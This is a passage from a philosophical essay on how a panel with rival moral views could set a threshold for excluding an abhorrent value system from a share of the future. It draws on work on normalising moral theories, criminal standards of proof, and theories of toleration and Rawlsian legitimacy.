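They propose to equalise the variance instead. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores for the options are spread around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives every theory the same spread. One can then weight the scores by credence and choose the option with the highest total.

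The authors give two arguments that equal say requires this. The first is that a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. The second borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose one starts with no idea how credence will be divided among the theories and slightly raises the credence in one of them. The decision should then improve by that theory's standards, and by the same amount whichever theory gained the credence. Variance meets this condition too. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord are more cautious in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They show that each argument would support a different measure of spread under other reasonable assumptions, and they tentatively prefer variance because it does well in both.

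On one moral view, including the Ordeal view is worse than excluding it by L_in, and on the other, excluding it is worse than including it by L_ex. If the panel has only these two options, giving both moral views the same variance makes L_in and L_ex equal. So r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, which is Ben's answer again.

A third option, such as giving the adherents half of the future, can change this drastically. If the Ordeal view is abhorrent, giving them half would be 50 times as bad as giving them 1%. If it is not, suppose that giving them half would be as unfair to everyone else as giving them nothing would be to them.

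| Option | Score if the view is abhorrent | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No share | 0 | −1 |
| 1% of the future | −1 | 0 |
| 50% of the future | −50 | −1 |
| Standard deviation, first two options | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, all three options | 23.3 | 0.47 |

With all three options included, the gap between no share and a 1% share is 1/23.3 on the first view and 1/0.47 on the second. The ratio falls from 1 to about 0.02, and the threshold for refusing the 1% share rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The new proposal makes a 1% share look trivial by comparison, even though nobody on the panel would vote to give them half.

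MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord know that removing an option nobody chose can change the result, and after some hesitation they accept this. They also point out that tactical voting isn't a problem for one person weighing several theories, because theories aren't agents and can't misrepresent their rankings. Panel members can, and they can also influence which options are considered. Ivo, for example, would benefit from asking a friend to propose giving his group half of the future, even if nobody chose that option.

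To avoid this, the panel could equalise the variance over all the decisions it might face instead of just this one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this version, though the book that two of them wrote with Bykvist leans the other way. One of their reasons is that setting the scale separately for each decision can lead people to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Another is that separate scales prevent a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. But the version they prefer requires a probability for each set of options that might come up, and people can reasonably disagree about those probabilities. It is also much harder to use.

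The panel would also have to decide what counts as a single option. In another of the book's examples, Sophie can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch either left or right, with no moral difference between the two. Treating these as separate options can change a theory's variance. The book's remedy is to assign each option a size and divide that size when the option is divided. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, notes that duplicate options don't affect Lockhart's method. It compares five methods and finds none that is clearly better in every way. Tarsney thinks the many ways to interpret "equal say" make any particular choice look arbitrary.

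### Must the stakes be equal?

A more basic objection to equal stakes is that some moral views imply that more is at stake than others do. Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to a theory, a judge should presumably count it as little.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree with this whenever the stakes can be compared. In the earlier example of the two kinds of utilitarian, if the view that counts animals values an animal's life at half a human's, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 500 on that view and 100 on the humans-only view. Making the best and worst worlds equal in value across the two views would shrink the 500 to 100. Each human life would then be worth only a fifth as much on the view that counts animals as on the humans-only view, just because animals matter as well. They compare this to the fear that the first atomic test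 would destroy the world. Nobody would treat the end of the world as no worse than a cancelled test just to give both hypotheses equal influence. They therefore recommend equalising variance only for theories whose stakes can't be compared at all.

Ann doubts that the Ordeal view is such a case. She will say that if it is abhorrent, including it means torment for a vast number of minds, whereas if it is not, excluding it means that some people have to give up a project. Assuming equal stakes would remove that difference before the judges had discussed it. Ivo could object too, since he thinks a wrongful exclusion might be a huge loss and won't want the panel to shrink it to match the loss Ann fears. Tarsney accepts that some claims about value may be weightier than others. To justify equal stakes, the panel would first have to show that nobody can compare these losses, which is a controversial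 claim about suffering and achievement.

Equal stakes is neutral in content, and for a fixed list of options it gives equally likely moral views equal influence, which is one kind of neutrality in effect. It may also be more useful to a panel than to a single undecided person, because Ann, Cara and Ivo are people, and it could be unfair to them if whoever thought the most was at stake always got their way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe a similar reason for limiting the influence of someone with enormously strong preferences, even if those preferences are real. This is a reason to share influence equally among people who disagree, but Ann could accept it and still believe that wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful exclusion.

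## Can rival moral views agree on a ratio for different reasons?

Ann, Cara and Ivo might each accept the same ratio for a different reason, which would make it neutral in justification. The criminal standard of proof seems to be neutral in this way, since people who disagree deeply about the purpose of punishment mostly agree that courts should convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Legal scholars have argued for decades about what justifies that standard, so there is a good record of how well the agreement holds up.

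### Ten guilty people and one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Teichman (2018) cites this maxim along with Benjamin Franklin's version, which has a hundred guilty people, and that of the medieval philosopher Maimonides, which has a thousand. If the numbers measure how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal, the formula for p* gives thresholds of about 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999.

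Blackstone probably did not work out his number. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), Epps traces the maxim's prominence largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no fully persuasive justification for the maxim today. He thinks it helps innocent defendants less than people assume, and that its effects on the whole justice system could even leave them worse off.

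Blackstone was also comparing numbers of people, whereas the formula compares how bad the two kinds of error are. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, warns that a threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them apart from the innocent. Suppose two courts use that threshold. Each hears some strong cases, with a 0.95 probability of guilt, and some weak ones, with a probability of 0.2. Both courts convict in all the strong cases and acquit in all the weak ones.

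| Court | Strong cases | Weak cases | False convictions | False acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 250 | 5 | 50 |
| Second | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The first court lets ten guilty people go for every innocent person it convicts, as Blackstone's maxim suggests. The second convicts five innocent people for every guilty person it lets go, although its jurors are as careful as the first court's. DeKay blames the wish for a particular ratio of errors, not the use of a threshold. A review on the legal website Jotwell quotes an example of the problem, in which a system produces 9 wrongful convictions and 90 wrongful acquittals in every 100 trials. That system would match Blackstone's ratio exactly but reach the wrong verdict in 99 of the 100 trials.

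Even "ten times as bad" needs care, because utilities probably have no natural zero. DeKay compares them to temperatures in Celsius, where 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C because the zero is arbitrary. People can still compare gaps between outcomes, such as L_ex and L_in.

### Counting the crimes

The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to replace the maxim with evidence. He estimated that each false acquittal in a trial for a violent crime enables more than 36 crimes, about seven of them violent, during the time the defendant would otherwise have spent in prison. As Picinali (2018) explains in *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?*, anyone who accepts both this estimate and a ratio of ten to one must think that convicting one innocent person is as bad as failing to prevent seventy violent crimes, which few people would say.

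Laudan's later book, *The Law's Flaws*, compares two risks to an ordinary American. According to a Rutgers review, he put the yearly chance of being falsely convicted of a violent crime at 1 in 22,700, and the chance of becoming the victim of a falsely acquitted violent felon at 1 in 2,300, about ten times higher.

Critics have attacked these figures. Gardiner (2016), in *In Defence of Reasonable Doubt*, argues that Laudan greatly overestimates the risk of becoming a victim, underestimates the cost of false convictions and uses a mistaken formula. According to Picinali, she objects that Laudan assumed prisoners commit no crimes while inside. *Laudan's Error* rejects his reasoning about how many guilty defendants go free. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (2015), Laudan admitted that one of his arguments, which assumes that about half of those acquitted at trial are guilty,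 did not rest on solid data, though he promised another argument that did. Picinali still thinks that people who take the victims of reoffending seriously are very unlikely to endorse ten to one, and he notes that one of Laudan's critics agrees.

Better statistics would not settle the ratio, because they cannot show how bad a false conviction is compared with a violent crime. Suppose a false acquittal leads to seven violent crimes, and ignore its other harms. Someone who thinks a false conviction is as bad as seven violent crimes should use a threshold of 0.5. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 21 should use 0.75, and only someone who thinks it is as bad as 70 should use 0.91. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* similarly objects that Laudan never gave a persuasive way to weigh one kind of error against the other.

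Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, accept that grounding the standard in decision theory would require a social consensus about the value of all four trial outcomes. They find that even legal scholars disagree about those values and about which equations to use. Part of the problem, they think, is that people still use Blackstone's ratio, which makes no sense as a statement about utilities. They also blame the belief that every plausible set of values leads to a very high standard, and see no theoretical basis for it. They propose better ways to ask people about their values and discuss a ranking of the four outcomes.

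A ranking is easier to agree on than a ratio, but it doesn't narrow the threshold much. Suppose two scholars agree that acquitting an innocent person is best, followed by convicting a guilty one, acquitting a guilty one and convicting an innocent one. The first scores these outcomes 100, 90, 80 and 0, and the second scores them 100, 90, 10 and 0. The gap between the right and wrong verdicts for an innocent defendant is 100 on both scales, but for a guilty defendant it is 10 on the first and 80 on the second. Their thresholds are therefore 100/110, or 0.91, and 100/180, or 0.56. Their shared ranking implies only that the threshold should be above one half, because the gap for an innocent defendant runs from the best outcome to the worst and so must be the larger of the two.

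Ann and Cara don't even rank the outcomes the same way, since Ann thinks a wrongful inclusion is worst and Cara thinks a wrongful exclusion is. Laudan and Saunders expect that people can probably work around the differences they can't resolve, and sometimes Ann and Cara could. If they shared a credence above 0.909 or below 0.091, they would vote the same way and wouldn't need to agree on a ratio. At a shared credence of 0.6, they would vote differently, so they couldn't avoid the disagreement.

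### A dialogue that gets stuck

Picinali wanted a justification for the criminal standard that people with different moral theories could all accept. He wrote his article as a dialogue, using arguments from the literature and some of his own. A consequentialist, who judges the standard by its results, opens by using Laudan's figures to argue that it is too high. A deontologist, who thinks that moral duties limit the pursuit of good results, tries to defend the standard.

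The deontologist argues that a lower standard would deliberately harm innocent people. The consequentialist answers that it would only accept a higher risk of harming them, and that every standard short of certainty accepts some risk. The deontologist replies that the state owes innocent defendants its best efforts to avoid convicting them. But states don't make their best efforts. They could add jurors, review every guilty verdict or exclude unreliable eyewitnesses, and they mostly choose not to because more guilty people would escape.

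The most promising defence relies on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The state itself does the harm when it convicts an innocent person, whereas a freed criminal who attacks somebody is responsible for the attack. The consequentialist replies that the state also has a duty to protect people from crime, including attacks by freed criminals. The deontologist concedes that the difference between doing and allowing harm probably isn't big enough to support such a high standard.

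A retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment, then offers a better argument. Preventing crime is a reason to punish people only if they deserve it, so the benefits of punishment shouldn't count until the court has established guilt. Without those benefits, a false acquittal is a moderate failure of justice and a false conviction is a grave one, which supports a high threshold. The consequentialist asks why proof beyond reasonable doubt should be enough to establish what somebody deserves, when a stricter test would do so better. More importantly, a consequentialist has no reason to ignore the benefits of punishment. The two sides reach an impasse, because each can only find fault with the other's reasoning or reject its premises.

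### The Intermediary

Picinali's last speaker, the Intermediary, takes no side between the moral theories and looks for something that supporters of all of them value. The Intermediary proposes respect for defendants, in the narrow sense that the state should give them a real opportunity to defend themselves. Deontologists and retributivists will probably see this as a right. Consequentialists can value it because courts that don't listen to defendants make more mistakes and lose the public's trust.

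The Intermediary then connects respect to the standard of proof. In a guilty verdict, the court declares categorically that the defendant did it, not that the defendant probably did it, because punishment is by definition for something a person has done. If the court convicts while there is still a reasonable account on which the defendant is innocent, it treats the reasons behind that account as if they didn't exist. The defendant's chance to speak was then a sham, however long it lasted. A lower standard would build this disregard into every trial, so it would show disrespect to all defendants, including the guilty.

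The consequentialist is willing to accept less respect for defendants in exchange for more true convictions. The Intermediary answers that nobody has to make this trade. Respecting defendants requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but convicting more criminals doesn't require a lower standard, since the state could spend more on police, forensic science or surveillance. People who want both should keep the standard and pursue convictions in other ways, even if they think convictions matter more than respect.

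This ingenious argument gives each side a reason of its own. It is weakest where it moves from "not necessary" to "no conflict". Suppose better forensic science would produce 500 more true convictions a year, and lowering the standard as well would produce another 300. A consequentialist trying to maximize true convictions would do both. Keeping the standard would then mean 300 fewer true convictions a year, and the parties would have to decide whether respect is worth giving up that many. Agreeing that respect has some value doesn't settle this, just as Ann and Cara could probably agree that both kinds of mistake are bad to some degree without agreeing on a ratio. Picinali expects consequentialists to say that respect matters much less than convictions, or that lowering the standard works better than the alternatives.

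The state could also avoid the disrespect by changing the verdict. A court could announce that it finds guilt 80% likely and impose a lighter sentence, which would acknowledge the defendant's reasons. Picinali mentions in a note that he is studying such verdicts. The Intermediary would say that such a sentence isn't punishment, but a consequentialist may not care whether it counts as punishment.

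Even if the argument works, it doesn't supply a ratio. Picinali considers it a merit that his argument supports the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" rather than a particular number. But people can agree on a phrase because each reads it differently, and in studies he cites, mock jurors assigned different probabilities to this one. That may be tolerable in a courtroom, where jurors deliberate and have to reach a verdict together. Ann and Cara, however, could both vote to exclude only views that are "abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt" and still disagree about which doubts are reasonable.

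### Starting from an open assumption

Günther doesn't try to satisfy every moral view. He says that decision theory can't determine what is just, and adds the moral assumption that a judge should aim only to give defendants what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. Deterrence and protecting the public from dangerous people don't count. A false acquittal is then a fixed loss of 1, and a false conviction is a loss of s, which grows with the severity of the punishment. The threshold is s/(s + 1). Since s is the inverse of the cost ratio r, this is p* again, and his guarantee of a threshold above one half means that s is always above 1.

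Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity, s. The maximum fixed term for murder in the Netherlands is 30 years, so s is 10 and the threshold is 10/11. Shoplifting carries up to four years and a fine, which gives an s of about 1.35 and a threshold of 0.57. If one year were a unit instead, the threshold would be about 0.97 for murder and 0.80 for shoplifting. Taken literally, the three-year unit also gives a one-year sentence an s of one third and a threshold of 0.25, which contradicts his guarantee. Adding 1 to every severity would fix this. Günther presents the numbers only as a proof of concept and leaves the choice of unit and scale to later work.

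Günther also says that, to presume innocence, the judge should start the trial with a credence in guilt of one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 9 to 1, so the evidence must be 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if not. The severity of the punishment therefore affects both the threshold and the starting credence, which Günther intends as an extra safeguard for defendants. Ann couldn't use this rule, because her threshold of 0.091 would give her a starting credence of 0.909 that the Ordeal view is abhorrent, and she would exclude it before hearing from anyone.

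A consequentialist will reject Günther's assumption, so Günther's justification for his threshold isn't neutral. But he tells readers which moral view the threshold rests on, and they can see how it would change without that view.

### When a moral view is on trial

The agreement about criminal trials may be imperfect, but it is much wider than any the judges have reached. It depends partly on the kind of question a jury has to answer. Lee (2016), in *Reasonable Doubt and Moral Elements*, asks readers to imagine judging whether a steak is medium rare. They might be unsure because the room is dark, which Lee calls doubt about facts. Or they might see the steak clearly but be unsure because it is on the border between rare and medium rare, which Lee calls doubt about norms. Jurors have doubts about norms when a crime is defined by words like "cruel" or "depraved".

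American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for moral terms such as "cruel" as well as for facts, and Lee thinks this is a mistake. Reasonable people often disagree about what is cruel, so a jury that followed the rule strictly would have to acquit whenever such disagreement arose. The same rule would nearly always protect the Ordeal view. Once the facts are known, the only doubts left about it are about norms, so its adherents would get their share as long as some reasonable person could defend them, however terrible it would be to include them wrongly.

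Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, shows how demanding a high standard becomes when people apply it to moral claims. He lists nine claims that a retributivist must believe to justify punishing someone, including that the defendant did it, that people have free will, and that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing. Someone who is 95% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 63% sure that all nine are true. Retributivists who demand 95% certainty about guilt would then have trouble justifying any punishment. Kolber thinks consequentialists are less exposed to this problem, because they also see a serious risk in failing to punish.

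Ann's case against the Ordeal view has the same structure. If it depends on five independent premises and she is 90% sure of each, she should be only 59% sure the whole argument is sound. Her credence that the view is abhorrent can be higher, since it could be abhorrent for some other reason. A threshold as high as the one in criminal trials would therefore exclude very few value systems, even among those most people find appalling. Cara might welcome that result, but Ann would say it shows the threshold is wrong.

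The cases also differ in who is being judged. In Picinali's dialogue, the consequentialist and the retributivist discuss how courts should treat a third person. The court will decide whether that person broke into a house, and the person's opinions about punishment won't affect the verdict. Ivo, however, takes part in the argument about the threshold while the panel decides whether his own moral view is fit to receive a share.

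That makes it much harder to find a premise everyone shares. Suppose the judges try respect. Ann says that respecting people rules out creating them as raw material for a triumph, so a wrongful inclusion is a terrible mistake. Ivo says he values respect just as much, but that it means trusting people to overcome hardship instead of treating them as too fragile to face it. He thinks the ordeals honour the minds who go through them. Cara thinks mainly of the adherents, who deserve to have their way of life taken seriously. All three accept the word, but Ann sets a higher ratio because of what she takes it to mean, Cara sets a lower one, and Ivo sees no harm in inclusion for a ratio to measure.

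The Intermediary's narrower sense of respect works better at first, because Ivo wants a chance to defend his view and Ann and Cara can agree that he should have one. But a fair hearing doesn't require a high threshold here. The Intermediary's argument depended on a categorical verdict, whereas the panel could tell Ivo that his view may well be acceptable but the risk is too great. That would acknowledge his reasons even though he would still lose his 1%.

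The practical half of the Intermediary's argument fails more clearly. A state can catch more criminals without convicting on weaker evidence, but the panel has no comparable way to protect the new minds while giving the adherents what they want, because they value the very thing Ann wants to prevent. The panel could grant the share on condition that every mind may stop its suffering at any time, but that would amount to a refusal if the adherents think an ordeal counts only when there is no way out.

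Other groups may reject even the right to a hearing. A harsher branch of the Ordeal view, for example, might hold that listening to the weak keeps them weak. If a ratio needs every party's agreement, this group can block any ratio it dislikes. If the others go ahead without it, they have excluded its moral view before applying any threshold. John Rawls looked for agreement only among reasonable people, but the judges would first have to decide whether Ivo is reasonable.

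## Who may set the limit when one party stands to be excluded?

Ann proposes that Ivo have no say over the cost ratio, because nobody should judge his own case. Ivo answers that if his group gets nothing, its 1% will presumably go to everybody else, so Ann gains from a high ratio just as he gains from a low one. If a stake in the outcome disqualifies people, nobody is left to choose the ratio. If it doesn't, Ann needs another reason to leave him out. The obvious one is that his view is abhorrent, but the panel hasn't decided that yet.

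Governments and religious minorities have had this argument for centuries, so much of the most useful work on it is about toleration.

### The paradox of drawing the limits

The philosopher Rainer Forst (2014) argues in *Toleration and Democracy* that toleration has three parts. People object to a belief or practice (if they were indifferent to it or approved of it, they wouldn't be tolerating it), they have reasons to put up with it anyway, and they have a limit beyond which those reasons no longer suffice. Ben, for example, dislikes the Ordeal view and thinks that people should be free to pursue odd projects, but he would refuse a share to a group that wanted suffering for its own sake.

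Toleration needs a limit, but the people beyond it will see it as arbitrary and intolerant. Forst calls this the paradox of drawing the limits. Some Germans want to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because they think it lies outside what a democracy should tolerate, while others call such a ban intolerant. After a Constitutional Court decision in 1995, Germans argued over whether it was intolerant to require crucifixes in state schools by law or intolerant to object to them, and both sides claimed to be tolerant.

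History gives reason to worry about limits that seem obvious at the time. In 1689 John Locke defended religious freedom but denied it to atheists, who he thought destroyed the basis of social order, and to Catholics, who he thought did not accept religion's proper place in civil society. *Toleration*, Forst's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that even "no toleration of the intolerant" is a dangerous slogan, because people often call a group intolerant out of their own intolerance.

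It also matters who sets the limit. In the Edict of Nantes of 1598, the French crown allowed Protestants to live in the kingdom's towns without harassment. The crown alone decided what to permit and on what conditions, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Forst calls this the permission conception of toleration. Goethe had such an arrangement in mind when he wrote that to tolerate people is to insult them. Forst prefers a respect conception, in which citizens who disagree deeply treat one another as equals and set the limits together, so that everyone both tolerates and is tolerated. He adds that democratic majorities often slip back into merely permitting minorities to exist. A panel that gave Ivo his 1% on terms it had set without him would be doing the same, even if the terms were generous.

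### Can any limit avoid taking sides?

The American literary scholar Stanley Fish thinks no one can set the limit without being arbitrary. According to Forst's encyclopedia entry, Fish concludes that if every limit is arbitrary, toleration ends as soon as somebody defines it.

Fish sets out much of the argument in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, a 1996 essay in the magazine First Things. He mainly criticizes John Stuart Mill's view that people should keep their opinions open to criticism and listen to every side. A person who believes that God has revealed the truth can't treat it as one opinion among many without giving up the belief. Fish quotes the political theorist Willmoore Kendall, who wrote that a society in which every question is open can only tell such a person, "You cannot enter into our discussions." On this account, liberal neutrality depends on a substantive judgment that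 public debate should be protected from people who care more about establishing the truth than about keeping the debate going.

Religious critics often accuse liberals of hypocrisy and ask them to be more open. Fish thinks this is a mistake. Liberals who admitted their enemies on equal terms would be giving up liberalism, and believers who ask to be included have already accepted liberal rules, when they should be trying to win. He doubts that argument could settle the matter, because people reason from first premises that their opponents deny. One person sees abortion as a sin against a God who gives life at conception, and another looks to science to determine when life begins. In his opinion, they can't agree on what they are discussing. In *Stanley Fish replies to Richard John Neuhaus*, he insists that both sides are reasoning, and that this is a sign of how little they share.

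Fish seems right that no limit will satisfy everybody. People who hold the harsher version of the Ordeal view, that listening to the weak keeps them weak, will see any rule about fair hearings as one that weak people made for themselves. But Fish exaggerates how little opponents have to talk about. Both sides of the abortion debate argue about whether a fetus can feel pain, and both think the answer matters. Some limits are also less arbitrary than others, even if none satisfies everybody. A rule against people who would silence everyone else and a rule against left-handed people both take sides, but the case for the first is much better. In *Church and State in Stanley Fish's Antiliberalism*, Owen (2014) similarly accepts Fish's critique of liberal neutrality while offering a qualified defence of liberalism.

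### Two kinds of intolerance

Forst replies that Fish's argument conflates two different things that people call intolerance. If a sect tries to ban all other religions and the state stops it, the sect is rejecting toleration as a norm, while the state is refusing to tolerate that rejection. Forst admits, though, that he can rely on this distinction only if there is a non-arbitrary way to draw the limit.

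Forst proposes that people who want to impose a rule on others owe them reasons that meet two standards, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity means that people may not refuse others what they demand for themselves, assume that others share their values, or appeal to higher truths that others don't accept. Generality means that everyone affected must in principle be able to share the reasons. He derives both standards from what he calls a basic right to justification, and he places the limit of toleration where somebody violates that right or other basic civil rights.

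Forst also argues that reason has limits. An ethical or religious position can be perfectly rational even though nobody can prove or refute it. A believer can therefore remain sure of her position and still see that it is not enough to justify a rule for people who don't share it. He credits this idea to Pierre Bayle, a seventeenth-century philosopher who, unlike Locke, extended toleration to atheists.

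Dina would have trouble meeting this test because her low threshold rests on the idea that extreme suffering may outweigh almost everything. Ivo rejects that idea, so she can't justify imposing the threshold on him just by appealing to it. Cara could do better by offering Ivo a rule under which any minority, including her own, keeps its share unless the case against it is very strong.

But Ivo has to justify his plan too, and it would affect the new minds most. He can tell the 95 in every 100 who overcome their suffering that they will be glad of it, but he can tell the other five only that most minds in their position did well. Whether those five could share that reason depends on whether it is acceptable to make a few suffer for nothing so that many can triumph, which is what Ann and Ivo disagree about. Forst's test improves the discussion by directing attention to what everyone owes the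 new minds instead of how disgusted the judges feel, but the judges can't use it to determine who is right.

### Does Forst's principle pass its own test?

In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst writes that people in such conflicts fight over the concept of toleration itself, which is not the conflict's "neutral counterpart". He and the philosopher Glen Newey agreed about this, except that only Forst would have added the words "descriptively speaking". Presumably he means that although people disagree about what toleration requires, some of them may be right. He ends his encyclopedia entry by asking whether any justification can be impartial without becoming one more position in the dispute.

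In *Diversity and the Limits of Liberal Toleration*, Besch (2010) argues that Forst's test for toleration doesn't meet Forst's own standard. Forst holds that such a test is itself tolerant only if reasonable people can't disagree about it, and he thinks his test qualifies because accepting it is part of being reasonable. Besch points out that many philosophers reject the idea behind the test, that a political principle is correct because everyone concerned could accept it. Moral realists, for example, think a principle can be correct whether or not anyone could accept it. They are intelligent and well informed, and they have long defended this position.

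Forst therefore faces a dilemma. If these philosophers are reasonable, then reasonable people disagree about his test, and by his own standard it isn't tolerant. If they are unreasonable, he has to show why without saying that reasonable people accept the test. Besch thinks the position also defeats itself. Betty, a realist, would have to abandon a central part of her outlook to accept the test, while Paul would not have to change anything, so the test isn't equally acceptable to both. Besch concludes that if being reasonable means accepting only what is equally acceptable to everyone, then being reasonable in this sense is itself unreasonable.

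Besch thinks Forst could avoid the problem by admitting that reasonable people may reject the test, but Forst would then have to give up either the test or his demand that it be beyond reasonable dispute. Besch also thinks that people can owe one another reasons without believing that agreement makes a reason good. For example, Ann might feel obliged to explain her threshold to Ivo, and to look for an explanation he could accept, while believing that the explanation is good because it is true.

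This is a serious problem for the claim that the test is neutral. It is less of a problem for applying the test to Ivo, who has demanded reasons from Ann throughout the dispute and can hardly deny that people owe each other reasons. The harsher branch can deny it, since its members have never asked anyone for reasons. So the test is neutral in content, but its justification is neutral only among people who already think they should justify themselves to one another.

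### Rawls's reasonable citizens

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) gives the best-known account of who those people are. According to his principle of legitimacy, a state uses its power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. So even a true religious doctrine can't justify coercion if reasonable citizens would reject it. Reasonable citizens, roughly, are willing to reason sincerely with others and to propose fair terms. They also accept that careful people can reach different conclusions, partly because of their different life experiences.

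Some readers find it insulting that Rawls denies some people a veto. Estlund (2012), in *The Truth in Political Liberalism*, replies that Rawls was being generous, because he gave standing to many views that are reasonable but mistaken. If every view had a veto, any justification would have to be acceptable to a Nazi ideologue, and Estlund says he has never heard anything in favour of that.

Ivo can make a fair case that he is reasonable. He is sincere, threatens nobody, asks for a modest share and accepts that Ann may honestly disagree. Ann will say that a reasonable person treats others as free and equal, which Ivo doesn't do if he creates them to put them through an ordeal. To choose between these arguments, the judges would have to decide much of what they hoped to avoid deciding.

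### The group that vouches for itself

A deeper problem remains even if everyone agrees on what "reasonable" means. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, David Estlund (1998) considers any rule that lets people use a claim to justify political power only if every member of a certain group could accept it, and that requires nobody else's acceptance. People use the rule itself to justify political power, so every member of the group must be able to accept it too.

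Suppose a rule gives everyone with red hair a veto over politics. Many redheads would think this absurd and reject the rule, so it fails its own test. Such a rule can pass only if the group is what Estlund calls insular, meaning that each member recognises the veto of every other member and of nobody else.

Several rival groups could be insular. Estlund imagines that the Branch Davidians, the religious group besieged at Waco in 1993, recognise the vetoes of all Branch Davidians and of nobody else. They would then pass the same test as Rawls's reasonable citizens. The groups can't all have the final word, because each denies the others' authority. Saying that reasonable people accept one another's authority doesn't settle which group should have the final word, since Branch Davidians accept one another's authority too.

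The judges could have the same trouble. Suppose Ann and Dina think that only their own objections should count, Ivo and his fellow adherent Jon think that only theirs should, and Cara thinks that all five should have a veto. Each pair forms an insular group. Cara doesn't belong to one, because the only group she recognises is all five of them, and the other four reject it. If passing the test were enough, Cara would be the only judge left out, even though she wants to include everybody.

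Estlund concludes that truth, rather than acceptance, has to pick out the right group. Someone who relies on Rawls's principle must claim that it is true, as well as acceptable to reasonable people. Other claims need only be acceptable. He compares these other claims to an agency's official findings. If the law gives the findings authority, an official can justify a smoking regulation by citing the finding that smoking causes cancer, even if she privately doubts it. But the agency can't gain that authority by finding that it has it.

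This answers the logical problem. But Estlund admits that the Branch Davidians can also claim that their rule is the true one. He replies that at most one side can be right, and that his account doesn't empower anyone to decide for others what the truth is. This is little help to a panel that has to decide, because Ann and Ivo could both accept everything Estlund says and each remain convinced that their own group is the correct one.

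### Can the defenders escape?

Siscoe and Schaefer defend Rawls's silence about truth against Estlund and other critics. But most of the replies that are relevant to the judges concern whether the principle has to pass its own test.

Lister (2010) argues in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that insular groups are not easy to find. If he is right, the test is harder to insist on. To illustrate, imagine nine people, numbered 1 to 9 in order of their moral views, who each regard as qualified every view within two places of their own. Persons 4, 5 and 6 all accept one another's views, but 4 also accepts the views of 2 and 3, and 6 also accepts those of 7 and 8. To make the group insular, 4 would have to reject the view of 3 and still accept the more distant view of 6. Making the group larger or smaller doesn't solve this, because people near its edges will usually accept some views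 outside it.

According to Lister, Estlund answers that accepting the correct account of who is qualified is itself a qualification. The group is then insular, because anyone who disagrees about its membership isn't a member. Lister objects that this makes the agreement true by definition. Everyone who met the standard would accept it, even if it were badly chosen. Ann could use the same device to make a panel unanimous about excluding Ivo.

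Defenders could instead say that the principle only stops people from using power, so it imposes nothing on those who reject it. Lister finds cases where it also requires people to support the use of power. In one, a woman opposes hate speech laws because she thinks free speech is essential to an autonomous life. She realises that reasonable people reject this idea of autonomy, and that the reasons everyone can share favour such a law. The principle then requires her to support a law she conscientiously opposes. Similarly, if not all reasonable people share Ann's belief about extreme suffering, she may have to vote to give Ivo resources for something she considers monstrous.

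Another possibility is to require everyone to agree on the decision but let them have different reasons for it. The principle itself then doesn't need to be acceptable to everyone. Picinali's Intermediary hoped for this kind of agreement, and it would suit the judges if there were a ratio that Ann, Cara and Ivo could all accept.

Lister prefers a weaker requirement, which he finds in the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A decision is legitimate if people can defend and attack it by arguing from values they share, even if they weigh those values differently. This is more realistic, and it would let democracies pass tax or policing laws that some reasonable people dislike. But both verdicts on the Ordeal view might meet this requirement, since Ann and Ivo both say they are arguing from respect for people.

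A rule that requires agreement must also specify what happens when there is none. For laws, the usual answer is that the state should do nothing, but Lister shows that it can be unclear which option counts as doing nothing. A law against domestic assault restricts violent husbands, but it also means that a neighbour who defends the victim is preventing a crime instead of committing one. In Ivo's case, the answer depends on the baseline, as neutrality in effect did. Ann can veto the grant if nobody owns the future to begin with, and Ivo can veto the refusal if everyone starts with an equal claim. Since there is a veto on each side, whoever chooses the default decides the outcome.

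Charles Larmore, another defender of this kind of liberalism, says more openly that it rests on a principle of respect for persons and that reasonable people can reject this principle. Estlund objects that the principle would then rule itself out, because it forbids justifying power by anything that reasonable people dispute. Larmore's position is untidy, but it seems to describe accurately what the judges would be doing. They would set the limit based on a moral commitment that most of them share, knowing that some of the people it excludes don't share it.

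Joseph Raz thinks this treats people unequally, because political decisions affect unreasonable people's lives as much as anyone else's. Lister replies that unreasonable people's lives still matter and that nobody is proposing to take away their votes or their freedom of speech, but that others don't have to treat their objections as decisive. That is a fair reply about ordinary politics, where people who lose an argument can vote again in a few years. It is less reassuring to Ivo, who would at least like to keep his vote, because the panel may divide the long-term future only once.

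### Voting on the ratio

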